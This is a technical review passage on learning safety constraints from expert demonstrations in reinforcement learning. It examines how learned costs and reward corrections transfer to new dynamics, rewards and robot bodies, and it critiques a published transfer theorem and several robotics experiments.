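The main experiments use the four seven-by-seven grid worlds from the previous section. The agent can move in eight directions, and the only reward is at the goal. Entering a forbidden cell incurs a cost of 1. Between source and target, the share of random moves rises from 5 to 10 per cent, and the goal's reward rises from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids. After transfer, the corrections produced policies that entered forbidden cells, while the learned costs produced policies whose violations fell towards zero and whose reward approached the expert's.

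The reward changes much more than the noise does. The goal is the only source of reward, so raising its value from 1 to 15 multiplies every policy's reward by 15. This cannot change which permitted policy is best, so an agent with an explicit constraint faces the same problem as before, apart from the noise. For an agent with a learned correction, the change has the same effect as dividing the correction by 15. The strongest penalties in the maps of the learned corrections are around 0.4, so in the fourth target they act like penalties of less than 0.03 in the source.

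A separate test on the first grid changes only the reward, with a small positive budget of 0.015:

| Goal reward in the target | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned correction | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Learned cost | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The correction was therefore large enough to work when divided by 1.4, but not by 1.6. In the main experiment, the first grid's goal is worth 2 in the target, so the higher reward could have caused that failure without any extra noise. This change is also only one of scale. The method assumes that the engineer knows the reward, so the engineer could see that it had doubled and double the correction too.

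Yue and colleagues report no experiment that tests a correction under new dynamics with an unchanged reward. Rescaling the penalty is not an easy fix in that case, because the engineer would have to solve the new problem to find out how large the penalty should be. The formula and the slow detour in the small grid show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

The remaining experiment uses the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for the distance it covers. The constraint forbids positions at or behind x = −3. In the target, Yue and colleagues multiply the reward by 1.1 and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each observation. The noise makes the controller's readings less accurate but doesn't change the robot's physics, so the experiment doesn't test new dynamics such as a heavier body or weaker motors. The correction reached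 a violation rate of zero sooner than the cost in the source, but it failed to prevent violations in the target, where the cost did better. The experiment made both changes at once and used three random seeds, so it's unclear which change caused the failure. If it was the reward, the penalty must have been less than 10 per cent above the minimum needed to prevent violations.

The correction in this test came from IRL-Base, the simplest version of Hugessen and colleagues' method. The agent used the correction as a fixed penalty in the target, which Hugessen and colleagues don't recommend.

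### Using the learned penalty as a constraint again

In their conclusion, Hugessen and colleagues claim that nothing is lost in transferability, because the function they learn can serve as a constraint in a new task, where a constrained solver would scale it by a new multiplier. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Yue and colleagues show that a penalty is fragile if its size stays fixed, and Hugessen and colleagues propose to let its size vary. Neither paper tests a correction that has been turned back into a constraint and moved to a new environment.

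The size of the penalty may need to vary even if the dynamics stay the same. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that two experts can share a constraint and an environment, and differ only in their rewards, with no single penalty explaining both. A constructed example shows why. Suppose an agent chooses once between a careful action, with zero reward and zero cost, and a risky action with a cost of 1. The risky action's reward is 1 in the first task and 2 in the second. If the expected cost can be at most one half, the best policy in both tasks is to take the risky action half the time. An unconstrained agent will mix the two actions only if they are worth the same to it, which requires a penalty of 1 in the first task and 2 in the second.

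Kim and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using a single cost function with a separate multiplier for each task, and they note that the impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to their method. Their solver also returns a random mixture of the policies it found along the way, not just the last one, which helps with the ties that arise at the right multiplier.

Turning a correction back into a constraint is harder than Hugessen and colleagues suggest when they describe the learned function as equivalent, up to a multiple, to the one a constrained method would learn. Many corrections explain the same expert, and some of them make terrible constraints. For example, the correction Δr = −r cancels the reward. Every policy is then optimal, including the expert's, so this correction is feasible by Yue and colleagues' definition. In the small grid, it puts a penalty of 10 on the goal. Used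 as a hard constraint, it would forbid the agent from ever reaching the goal.

Clipping the penalty to between 0 and 20 still allows this solution. The extra term in IRL-Plus discourages it by discouraging penalties wherever the expert goes, including at the goal. IRL-Plus is therefore the more promising starting point for reuse as a constraint, although Yue and colleagues tested only IRL-Base.

The engineer also has to choose a budget, which a correction doesn't include. A neural network may give a harmless cell a penalty of 0.01, which hardly affects an agent that weighs it against reward, but a budget of zero would forbid the cell. One option is to follow the single-task method of Kim and colleagues, which sets the budget to the cost of the expert's demonstrations under the learned function. This is sensible in the source, but that budget may be too generous or too strict once P changes.

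### Whether a larger penalty would be enough

A simpler idea is to keep the penalty fixed but make it very large. For a hard constraint, this works if, whenever the agent could take a forbidden action, it can instead avoid all forbidden actions from then on. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, the agent can collect at most Rmax/(1 − γ) from any point onwards. With a penalty larger than this on each forbidden action, taking one leaves the agent with a negative total, while avoiding them leaves it with at least zero. This comparison doesn't depend on the transition law, so the penalty is sufficient in any target that meets the condition and has rewards in the same range.

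For the small grid with a goal worth 20 and no noise, the formula gives a penalty of about 67, which is about thirteen times as large as the agent needs. If the engineer is sure which actions are forbidden, the excess is harmless.

The condition fails when violations happen by chance. Suppose the straight route in the target runs alongside the forbidden cell, and the agent stumbles into the cell with probability q. With the goal worth 10, the straight route is worth 2.499 more than the detour before the penalty, and the expected penalty is q times the size of the penalty. Even a penalty of 1,000 won't deter the agent if it stumbles less than about once in 400 trips, whereas a hard constraint rules the route out for any q above zero. For any penalty the engineer picks, there is a target in which violations are rare enough for the agent to risk them.

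Delay has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.7, a penalty that arrives ten steps after the decision that made it unavoidable is discounted to less than 3 per cent of its original size, so it has to be about 35 times as large to deter the agent equally. With weaker brakes, a collision becomes unavoidable earlier and may happen later, so a penalty on the collision deters the agent less just as the dynamics become more dangerous. The engineer could avoid this by penalising every action that leads into the backward reachable tube, but the tube depends on P′.

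Enlarging the penalty also enlarges the learner's mistakes. If a correction puts a penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell and 0.05 on a harmless one, multiplying it by 100 raises the harmless cell's penalty to 5, which may be enough to make the agent avoid a safe route. Very large penalties can also make training difficult. Hugessen and colleagues recommend capping the learned penalty because this can keep training from diverging.

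*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post about the method of Hugessen and colleagues, describes two policies that learned to stay in the right-hand lane but hardly moved forward in a simulator for small self-driving robots. One had a reward designed by hand, and the other had a reward inferred entirely from the expert. The post attributes their failure to a lane rule so strict that it outweighed driving. A third policy, with a simple reward for speed plus a learned correction, drove well, and on the larger track it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as a policy with the speed reward alone. But it left the lane more often than the two that barely moved. The experiment didn't vary the size of a single penalty, so it only illustrates the trade-off between staying in the lane and moving forward.

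Sometimes an agent cannot do its job without a small risk of violating the constraint. If a trip earns a reward of 4 and every route carries at least a 1 per cent risk of an accident, any penalty above 400 keeps the agent at home, as would a risk budget of zero. With a positive budget, the engineer can permit a 1 per cent risk directly, and that limit stays the same whether the reward is 4 or 40. With a penalty, the engineer would have to recalculate, for each new reward and transition law, which values are low enough for the agent to make the trip but high enough to keep it from taking shortcuts.

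## How much reward a transferred constraint can cost

The easiest constraint to transfer safely forbids everything the expert did not do. Suppose the expert walked to the upper bridge in still air, but in the target environment a gust sometimes blows the agent one step off the path. The expert never stood there, so the constraint forbids every action there. No policy can prevent the gust, so none satisfies the constraint, which is safe only because it rules out every policy.

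Yue and colleagues therefore look for a second guarantee, on reward. For a hard constraint there is a simple one. If ĉ permits the target's best safe policy, an agent that maximises reward under ĉ earns at least as much as that policy, whatever else ĉ forbids. If the best safe policy does run into a marked pair, let T be the step at which this first happens. The agent can copy the best policy until then and do something else afterwards. Provided that it always has a permitted way to continue, and that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, it loses at most

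E[γᵀ] Rmax/(1 − γ).

With T = 10, this is less than 3 per cent of the largest possible total at γ = 0.7, but 90 per cent of it at γ = 0.99.

Using this bound requires knowing the target's best safe policy, and therefore the true constraint. Yue and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by bounding the loss in terms of how well ĉ explains the expert under the old dynamics and how much the dynamics have changed.

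### What ε-transferable means

Their guarantee concerns a penalised objective with an entropy bonus. For a cost c and an occupancy measure ρ, the score is

J(c, ρ) = Σ ρ(s, a) [r′(s, a) − λ′c(s, a)] + α H(ρ),

where r′ is the target's reward, λ′ is its multiplier, H(ρ) is the average entropy of the agent's choices and α sets the weight of the bonus. Let ρ* be the true optimum in the target, the occupancy measure with the highest score under c*. The inferred cost ĉ is ε-transferable if

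max J(ĉ, ρ) − J(ĉ, ρ*) ≤ ε,

with the maximum taken over everything the agent can do under P′. In other words, the true optimum must still look nearly optimal when ĉ replaces c*. Occupancy measures add up to one, so ε is an average per step, and it includes entropy as well as reward.

The definition and the theorem built on it adapt a result about rewards by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the gap the other way round: they train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true one. The direction matters. Take an agent that chooses once between two actions, with α = 0.1:

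| Error in ĉ | Truly optimal frequency of the action | Frequency under ĉ | Gap as Yue and colleagues define it | Gap the other way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a prohibition | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Adds a needless prohibition | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The version for costs is very sensitive to needless prohibitions but only slightly to missing ones. This makes it suitable for a guarantee about reward, but a small ε is poor evidence of safety.

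### The angle between two transition laws

Demonstrations under transition law P cannot distinguish costs that differ by a shaping term (E − γP)V. These terms form a subspace of the space of cost functions. Another transition law has its own subspace, and principal angles measure the tilt between the two. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The largest, θ, matters here. If θ is zero, demonstrations under either law leave the same differences between costs undetected.

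The left/right example with the swapped destinations is small enough to work out by hand. It has four state-action pairs that matter: going right, going left, being at F and being at G. With the end state's value fixed at 0, shaping terms fill three of the four dimensions. The remaining direction corresponds to the one thing behaviour can reveal, the total cost of going right minus the total cost of going left:

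source: c(right) − c(left) + γc(F) − γc(G)

target: c(right) − c(left) − γc(F) + γc(G).

The coefficients are (1, −1, γ, −γ) in the source and (1, −1, −γ, γ) in the target. The angle between these two directions is also the largest principal angle between the shaping subspaces, so

cos θ = (2 − 2γ²)/(2 + 2γ²) = (1 − γ²)/(1 + γ²).

At γ = 0.7 this gives an angle of about 70°. If the swap affects only 10 per cent of the transition probability, so that going right still leads to F nine times in ten, the last two coefficients shrink to ±0.8γ and the angle is about 5.7°. A lower discount factor also reduces the angle, because the states that the agent's actions lead to then contribute less to its return.

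For larger problems, a computer can find the angles with a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that

sin θ ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) √(S/A) ‖P − P′‖,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ‖P − P′‖ is the most that the difference between the two laws can stretch a vector of length one. Similar laws therefore have a small angle, but the converse fails. In one of their examples, the agent lands in the first of two states with probability 0.75 under one law and 0.25 under another, whatever it does. The angle is zero, because a shift that is the same for every state and action only adds a constant to each shaping term, and constants are themselves shaping terms. A fixed budget is still sensitive to such constants, so a zero angle doesn't guarantee that a policy stays within one.

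### From the source gap to the target gap

Let Δ = λ′(c* − ĉ) be the error in the penalty, and let ‖Δ‖ be its ordinary length. Let d(Δ) be the length of what remains after subtracting from Δ the closest shaping term under P, and let d′(Δ) be the same quantity for P′. The argument has three steps.

It starts from a gap in the source. Suppose the true optimum is at most ε₁ short of optimal when ĉ scores it under P. With an entropy bonus, different penalties produce different behaviour unless they differ by shaping, so a small gap implies a small distance:

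d(Δ) ≤ √(2ε₁/σ),

where σ is a constant that depends on the problem.

The next step changes the subspace. An error that was invisible under P may become visible under P′, but only to the extent that the subspaces are tilted:

d′(Δ) ≤ d(Δ) + ‖Δ‖ sin θ.

The last step turns the distance back into a gap. The entropy bonus also prevents the best policy from reacting too sharply to a small change in the penalty, so the target gap is at most d′(Δ)²/(2η), where η is another constant. Together the steps give

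ε = (‖Δ‖ sin θ + √(2ε₁/σ))² / (2η).

The source gap ε₁ combines the old transition law with the target's reward and multiplier. If the reward has changed, the expert never acted under that combination, so an engineer can't conclude from a good match with the demonstrations that ε₁ is small.

### An error in the printed theorem

The theorem that Yue and colleagues print is different:

ε = 2 max{ d₁² sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/σ } / η, with d₁ = d′(c* − ĉ).

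The factor of ½ in front of sin²θ doesn't follow from the paper's proof, which gives d₁² sin²θ. This error matters only when the two terms are similar in size, in which case the bound should be up to 46 per cent larger. The multiplier is also missing from d₁. In the two-column grid with a goal worth 20, the penalty on the forbidden cell had to exceed 4.998, and omitting a multiplier of that size makes the d₁² term about 25 times too small.

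The third difference is more serious because the second step of the printed proof uses d′(Δ) where the argument needs the ordinary length ‖Δ‖. The stated justification is that one may choose the closest representatives of the two costs by first subtracting a shaping term under P′, but that subtraction also changes the distance under P. If ĉ explains the source perfectly, then d(Δ) = 0 and the printed step becomes d′(Δ) ≤ d′(Δ) sin θ, which is false unless d′(Δ) is also 0 or θ is 90°. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the problem by using the largest ordinary distance between any two rewards that the learner considers.

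In the left/right example, the theorem fails as well as its proof. Let the true cost be 1 at F and the inferred cost be γ for going right, with γ = 0.7, α = 0.1 and a multiplier of 2. Episodes start at s₀, F or G with equal probability, so the agent visits every state. The two costs produce identical behaviour in the source, so ε₁ = 0. The paper's formula gives η = 0.0009. The table compares the bounds with the exact gap for three sizes of swap.

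| Transition probability swapped | Largest angle | Exact gap | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05° | 0.00000007 | 0.0000000006 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 5.7° | 0.004 | 0.08 | 33 |
| 100% | 70° | 0.04 | 645 | about 2,900 |

In the first row, the exact gap is about a hundred times the printed bound. As the swap shrinks, so does d₁, which makes the printed bound fall with the fourth power of the change, while the exact gap falls only with the square. The bound is therefore below the gap for any small enough change.

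The corrected bound holds in every row but is too loose to be useful. No policy in this problem can have a gap above 0.04, so a bound of 33 doesn't exclude any possible gap. The bound drops below 0.04 only when the swap affects less than about 0.4 per cent of the transition probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a cruder bound, 2d′(Δ), which doesn't depend on η. For the 10 per cent swap it gives about 0.35, which is far below 33 but still almost nine times the largest possible gap.

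### A guarantee about penalties

Yue and colleagues present the theorem as a result about hard constraints, but its entropy bonus is incompatible with such constraints. With any finite multiplier, the best policy gives every action some probability, including the forbidden ones. In the example, the source agent still goes right 1.8 per cent of the time. A larger multiplier lowers this probability but never to zero, so no finite multiplier satisfies a budget of zero. The theorem therefore compares two penalised problems and doesn't directly bound the reward that an agent loses by obeying ĉ as a hard constraint.

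It also makes the strong assumption that every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time, μ_min, in every state where a cost-free action exists. This fails if the agent always starts at s₀, because a policy that always goes right never visits G. The usual remedy is to start some episodes in every state, which is easy in a simulator but awkward with a real car, since some episodes would have to start in the middle of a skid. The result that Yue and colleagues borrow for their first and last steps also requires visits to forbidden states, so some episodes in the example start at F. Under a hard constraint, no policy would be permitted if episodes could start there.

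The theorem also assumes that the same multiplier λ′ applies to both costs. Suppose ĉ is twice c*. A solver that chose its own multiplier for ĉ could use λ′/2 and obtain the same policy. Because the theorem keeps λ′ fixed, it counts this harmless difference in scale as an error. The assumption therefore removes the main advantage of a transferred constraint over a transferred penalty, which is that the solver can choose a new multiplier.

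Letting the multiplier adjust would be hard to analyze. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026) study several agents that jointly control a linear system with quadratic costs in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*. They prove that, without constraints, the loss from transferring inferred costs grows in proportion to the errors in those costs and the change in the dynamics. Extending the proof to problems with constraints would require knowing how the optimal multipliers respond to a small change, and the paper's conditions for the multipliers can have several solutions.

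### Why the constant is so small

If ĉ doesn't explain the source perfectly, σ dominates the bound. For the usual (Shannon) entropy, the value that Yue and colleagues give contains the factor

exp(−2R/((1 − γ)α)),

where R is the largest size that the reward minus the penalty can have at a single step. With R = 1, γ = 0.7 and α = 0.1, this is about 10⁻²⁹.

The other factors make the requirement even stricter. For a problem the size of the seven-by-seven grids, with 49 states and eight actions, assume generously that μ_min is 1/49 and that no two candidate penalised rewards are more than 1 apart. Even with unchanged dynamics, guaranteeing a target gap of 0.01 would then require a source gap below about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The number of demonstrations that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove sufficient for learning a reward grows with the inverse square of the source gap, so it would be around 10⁸⁷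 here.

Using a different regulariser, the Tsallis entropy, removes the exponential factor. With the same figures, the source gap would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is a much looser requirement but still far smaller than any experiment could achieve. The constants tend to be large, but the results are sufficient conditions for the worst case, so a large bound is not evidence that transfer will go badly.

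The exponential comes from the probability of the agent's rarest action. When an agent almost never takes an action, a large change in the action's penalty hardly alters the agent's behaviour, so the penalty is hard to infer from that behaviour. This is the case for forbidden actions, which a good expert almost never takes. The constant also gets worse as the constraint gets stricter, because a larger penalty increases R. With R = 5, the exponential factor falls to about 10⁻¹⁴⁵.

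### What determines the loss

The corrected formula is still a reasonable guide to where a loss comes from. Even when ĉ explains the source perfectly, the term ‖Δ‖ sin θ remains. This term comes from the shaping part of the error, which more demonstrations under the same dynamics cannot remove.

Prior knowledge can reduce that part. In the left/right example, an engineer who knows that the rule is about places, not actions, can rule out the cost on going right. The expert visits s₀ and G, so a hard constraint cannot put a cost on either. That leaves only costs at F, which differ in size but, as hard constraints, all forbid the same thing under any dynamics. The printed theorem measures the error only after removing shaping, which makes this remedy harder to see.

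The angle also treats all errors of the same length alike, wherever they fall. For rewards, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a local measure of how strongly the best policy under the new dynamics responds to each kind of error. In the left/right example, this response depends on how often the agent is at s₀ and how evenly it divides its choices there. With a 10 per cent swap, the local estimate is 0.0007 when computed from the learned policy's choices and 0.007 when computed from the true optimum's. The exact gap, 0.004, lies between them, whereas the corrected worst-case bound was 33.

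Such an estimate needs a policy already close to the right one, so Villin and colleagues collect data from all the available dynamics before relying on the estimate. Their guarantee for other dynamics still includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

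## Experiments that moved learned constraints to other robots and objects

Several groups have tested how transferred constraints behave on ordinary robots, which worst-case bounds don't show. In most of these experiments, they freeze the learned cost function and train a new policy under it in the target environment. The policy can adapt to the new dynamics P′ by trial and error, so only the cost function carries over from the source.

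### From a walking robot to other bodies

Anwar and colleagues learned their constraint on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state variables and eight motor torques. The robot earns reward for moving away from its starting point. Because it walks backwards more easily than forwards, the constraint forbids every position with x < −3. The learner received 45 expert demonstrations of 500 steps each.

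They then used the constraint on two other robots. One was an Ant with two legs disabled by holding their motor torque at zero. The other was Point, a much simpler robot that earns reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10. About 40 per cent of that circle lies in the forbidden region, so Point has to cut the circle short on one side.

Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One trains a classifier to separate the expert's trajectories from an unconstrained agent's. The other, GAIL-Constraint, adapts the imitation-learning method GAIL by adding log ζ to the known reward. In learning curves averaged over five random seeds, both GAIL-Constraint and their own method matched the expert on the original Ant. On the new robots, only their method matched the expert. Both baselines avoided all violations there, but earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints,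 even though that agent's episodes ended at its first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines' constraints were too restrictive.

The functions learned by GAIL-Constraint and the main method performed equally well in the source, but only the main method's function worked in the target. A good match with the expert therefore did not predict which function would transfer.

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both transfers with ten seeds. Their method, designed for random transitions, did slightly better than that of Anwar and colleagues. It did much better in both reward and violations than the other two methods they tested, one of which was a GAIL-based baseline built in the same way as GAIL-Constraint. This GAIL-based approach did much worse than the best method in both papers, but the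 results differ on how it fails, since Anwar and colleagues found that it had no violations.

### Whether position alone makes transfer easy

A network that takes all 113 of the Ant's state variables as input can't run on Point, which has no legs. Anwar and colleagues explain in a footnote that they therefore repeated the source experiment and trained the cost network only on the Ant's x and y coordinates. The constraint they transferred to Point thus used nothing specific to the Ant's body. The footnote implies that they kept the original network for the Ant with disabled legs, because the two Ants have the same states and actions.

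Much of the transfer comes from the choice of these inputs. The true constraint is x < −3 for any body, so a learned constraint that marks that whole region meets the inclusion condition for every body. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* points out that arguments for transfer often assume features like these, which don't depend on the system's dynamics.

The network could still have failed on Point, because Point's task takes it up to about 9.5 units to either side along the line x = −3, where the Ant's demonstrations may have contained few positions. The success on Point is therefore some evidence that the network learned a boundary extending beyond the expert's usual paths. A network that marked every place the expert rarely visited as unsafe would have blocked the circle, which may be what happened to the baselines.

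The Ant with disabled legs has a different transition law, since the same commands move it differently. But transferring a constraint from the intact Ant to the damaged one is the easier direction, because the intact Ant can imitate the damaged one by applying no torque to the same legs. The damaged Ant can do only what the intact one can also do, so, as with the two cars, an accurate constraint should not reduce its safety or reward if its policy plans ahead. The reverse test would have been harder, because a constraint learned from the damaged Ant might have been needlessly strict for the intact one. Even that difference might have been small, since a walking robot can probably stop within a short distance, which would make its tube only slightly larger than the forbidden region.

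Baert and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks use relatively simple constraints, often on location, and call for harder ones that involve several objects. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) describes a still narrower transfer. A robot learned to avoid four cups, and the same robot still avoided the same cups when the researchers gave it new starting points and goals.

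### A tray with a different object on it

In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) tested constraints on quantities other than position. They also dropped the assumption that the expert's reward is known. If a learner starts with the wrong reward, its cost function has to compensate for the error. For example, if the assumed reward for reaching a certain spot is too low, the learner may penalize being anywhere else, which will mislead an agent with a different goal.

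Their method splits the expert's overall reward r into a task reward r_p and a residual r_c:

r = r_p + r_c.

Inverse reinforcement learning first finds an overall reward r, and a policy π that behaves like the expert. The method then looks for the task reward whose own policy π_p comes closest to π, by minimising

E[ D(π_p(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average runs over the states that π visits. Whatever the task reward can't account for becomes the residual, and the learned cost is −r_c. The two steps run together during training.

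The split is possible only because the engineer restricts the task reward to a few chosen features. For example, when the robot carries an object on a tray, the features are the positions of the tray and the goal. A reward based on these can explain why the tray moves to the right, but not why it moves gently enough to keep the object upright. The reason for moving gently should therefore end up in the residual, which the engineer can combine with a new task reward.

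In the target setting, a constrained solver chooses a new multiplier for the residual. Jang and colleagues set the cost limit to the highest cost of any single step in the demonstrations and intend it to apply at every step. But their published objective limits only the average cost, so a policy could exceed the limit on half its steps if it stayed far enough below it on the rest.

This method separates the constraint from the task, but not necessarily from the source dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning can't detect a shaping term (E − γP)V in the overall reward. Because the task reward can use only a few features, much of any such term would end up in the residual. With a new object, part of it would then act as a real penalty or bonus.

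Jang and colleagues used three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations of each:

| Task | What the learner observes | True constraint | What changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a tray | Position, speed and tilt of tray and object; goal | Object tilts by at most 15° | Two new objects; new starts and goals |
| Following a wall | Displacement from goal; distance to wall | Distance stays between 0.1 and 0.15 | 100 new curved walls |
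| Wiping a surface | Displacement and velocity relative to goal; contact force | Contact force of at least 0.8 | 100 new curved surfaces |

A new object changes the transition law directly, because a movement of the tray that topples one object may leave another standing. The new walls don't change the robot's mechanics, but they change how its actions affect its distance to the wall. A step to the right keeps the robot at the same distance from a flat wall but brings it closer to one that slopes towards it. A rule about which way to step might therefore not apply at the new wall, although a rule about distance still does.

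The five baselines included GAIL-Constraint, the method of Anwar and colleagues, and a simple rule that keeps every feature within the range seen in the demonstrations. In the new environments, Jang and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate on all three tasks and usually reached the goal. For the tray, they ran 6,000 tests and counted a success when the tray and the object reached the goal with the object upright. Their success rate was as high as 89.1 per cent. They reported that the largest gap to the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues, was 72 per cent, with the new objects.

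They attribute the baselines' drop with new objects to traces of the old task in the learned costs. A separate test on 100 simulated reaching problems supports this. Their residual had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the baselines' costs correlated strongly with it. But no object changed in that test, so it can't rule out that the drop came instead from traces of the old object's dynamics in the baselines' costs. For example, a bar that is tipping quickly may already be impossible to save while its tilt is still below 15°. A learner that observes how fast the bar is turning can mark such states as forbidden, and they would be different for an object of another shape.

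Jang and colleagues also ran the tray task on a real robot arm. It learned the constraint from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. They present this as a demonstration and report no violation rates. During training, a motorised mechanism put the object back on the tray whenever it fell. The constraint therefore shaped the finished policy but didn't prevent falls while the robot was learning, which would matter more with a fragile load.

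### Grids in which the learner saw new demonstrations

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, moved learned penalties between nine-by-nine grids. They call these penalties soft constraints, but they set no budget for violations, so the penalties are closer to reward corrections. Each penalty belongs to one of 92 features: 81 cells, eight actions and three colour categories (blue, green or none). The penalty is 50 for a forbidden feature and 4 for an ordinary step, and the reward for reaching the goal is 10.

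For each transfer, Glazier and colleagues gave the learner 50 demonstrations in one grid. They then generated a second grid with a new start and goal, moved the coloured and forbidden cells, and supplied 50 more demonstrations from it. One learner started with the penalties from the first grid and another started from scratch. Over 50 random grids, the learner with the earlier penalties improved faster, earned more reward and produced trajectories closer to the demonstrations.

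This experiment tests whether starting from an old constraint helps a learner, not whether the constraint works without new demonstrations. Much of the old constraint is out of date, because penalties on particular cells no longer apply once the forbidden cells move, but the new demonstrations can correct this. Only the penalties on colours and actions should carry over. The learner that started from the old constraint also had 100 demonstrations in total, while the other learner had 50. Glazier and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to having information from both sets.

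The experiment doesn't test a change of dynamics either, because actions in every grid had the same 10 per cent chance of failing and causing a random move instead. The reward scale also stayed the same, so the problem that made reward corrections fail in Yue and colleagues' experiments didn't arise.

### Constraints on order and timing

*ILCL* learns constraints as logical formulas, which can require a condition to hold always, eventually, or until another condition is met. Each basic condition compares one state variable with a threshold. A genetic algorithm searches for a formula that accepts every demonstration and rejects as many trajectories from earlier policies as possible. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a new policy under that formula, and the two steps alternate.

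In one navigation task, the agent must stay more than 0.2 from any red region, and more than 0.25 from any blue region until it comes within 0.08 of a green one. One learned formula has almost the same structure, with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Because the variables are distances to the nearest region of each colour, the formula still makes sense when the regions move. The researchers gave every method the features that the true constraint uses, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learner could find those features itself.

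The dynamics changed in only some of the tests. In the two navigation tasks, the researchers changed the number, size and position of the regions and enlarged the workspace, but the agent's dynamics stayed the same. In the wiping task, they varied the shape of the surface, which affects how a given push changes the contact force. In the remaining task, the robot had to insert a peg into a shallow hole while maintaining contact. The hole tilted by at most 10° in training and by 45° or 90° in either direction in the tests. The state variables are measured relative to the hole, so tilting it also changes the direction of gravity in those coordinates. The researchers did not deliberately change the robot's motors, its mass or the amount of noise in any of the simulated tests.

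In the new environments, policies trained under the learned formulas had the lowest violation rates of all the methods, but they still violated the true constraint in 63.3 per cent of episodes on the peg task. All but one of the baseline results were above 85.9 per cent, and the exception came from a method that often got stuck at the start of the wiping task. The measure is strict because a single bad step counts against the whole episode. The violations were usually slight.

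The paper attributes the high figure partly to the solver, which uses a penalty and so sometimes trades the constraint for reward. To separate this from errors in the formulas themselves, the researchers took one example formula for each task and examined 1,000 trajectories that obeyed it:

| Task | True constraint violated | Reward (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid red always, and blue until green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
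| Visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg in hole | 11.2% | 0.95 |

This is better evidence than a policy's overall violation rate of whether obeying the learned constraint is enough for safety. On the peg task, most violations seem to come from policies that disobeyed the learned formula. The comparison is rough because the 63.3 per cent covers five learned formulas and the 11.2 per cent covers one.

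The researchers also took a peg constraint learned in simulation and trained a real robot arm under that constraint for four hours and up to 10,000 steps per experiment. The arm inserted the peg into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°. Moving from a simulator to a real arm changes the dynamics by an unknown amount, and the paper gives no violation rates for these trials.

### The missing test

Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that a constraint on a well-chosen variable can still hold with a new body, object or surface if the agent is allowed to retrain. They are much weaker evidence that constraints learned from a system's full state can do so. Position, tilt, distance and contact force mean the same thing in the target system, and in most of the tests the researchers either selected such variables or gave the learner a state that already contained them.

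None of the experiments kept a fast-moving robot's task, reward and surroundings the same while changing how quickly it could stop or turn. Disabling the Ant's legs comes closest, but the Ant walks, and the transfer went only from the stronger body to the weaker one. Neither the grid worlds nor the half-cheetah test of Yue and colleagues changed how well a robot could brake.

The obvious next experiment is to train a new policy for each of the two Dubins cars using the constraint learned from the other car, then compare its violations and reward with those of a policy trained with the true obstacle.

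## Learning from several systems and planning for uncertain dynamics

If a constraint learned from one car fails on another, the demonstrations may have covered too few situations, or many situations but only one set of brakes. Demonstrations of more tasks help with the first problem. The second requires demonstrations from other systems, or a method that separates the constraint from the dynamics and recomputes what is safe for the new car.

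### More tasks under the same dynamics

A learner with an entropy bonus visits every state it can reach, so the constraint that best separates it from a single expert forbids every state the expert did not visit, as Kim and colleagues point out. They therefore use K tasks with different known rewards r¹, …, rᴷ and look for one cost that all the experts share:

max over c, min over π¹, …, πᴷ, max over λ¹, …, λᴷ of Σᵢ [ J(πᵢᴱ, rⁱ − λⁱc) − J(πⁱ, rⁱ − λⁱc) ].

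In each round, the algorithm solves K constrained problems under the current cost. It then picks a new cost that is high where the K learners go and low where the K experts go. One expert may avoid a place only because it is out of the way. If another expert's route passes through that place, this shows that it is permitted.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant in a maze, where the ant could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks ended in a different part of the maze's right-hand side or started from a different corner. A network trained on one task learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking the largest, also gave poor maps. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

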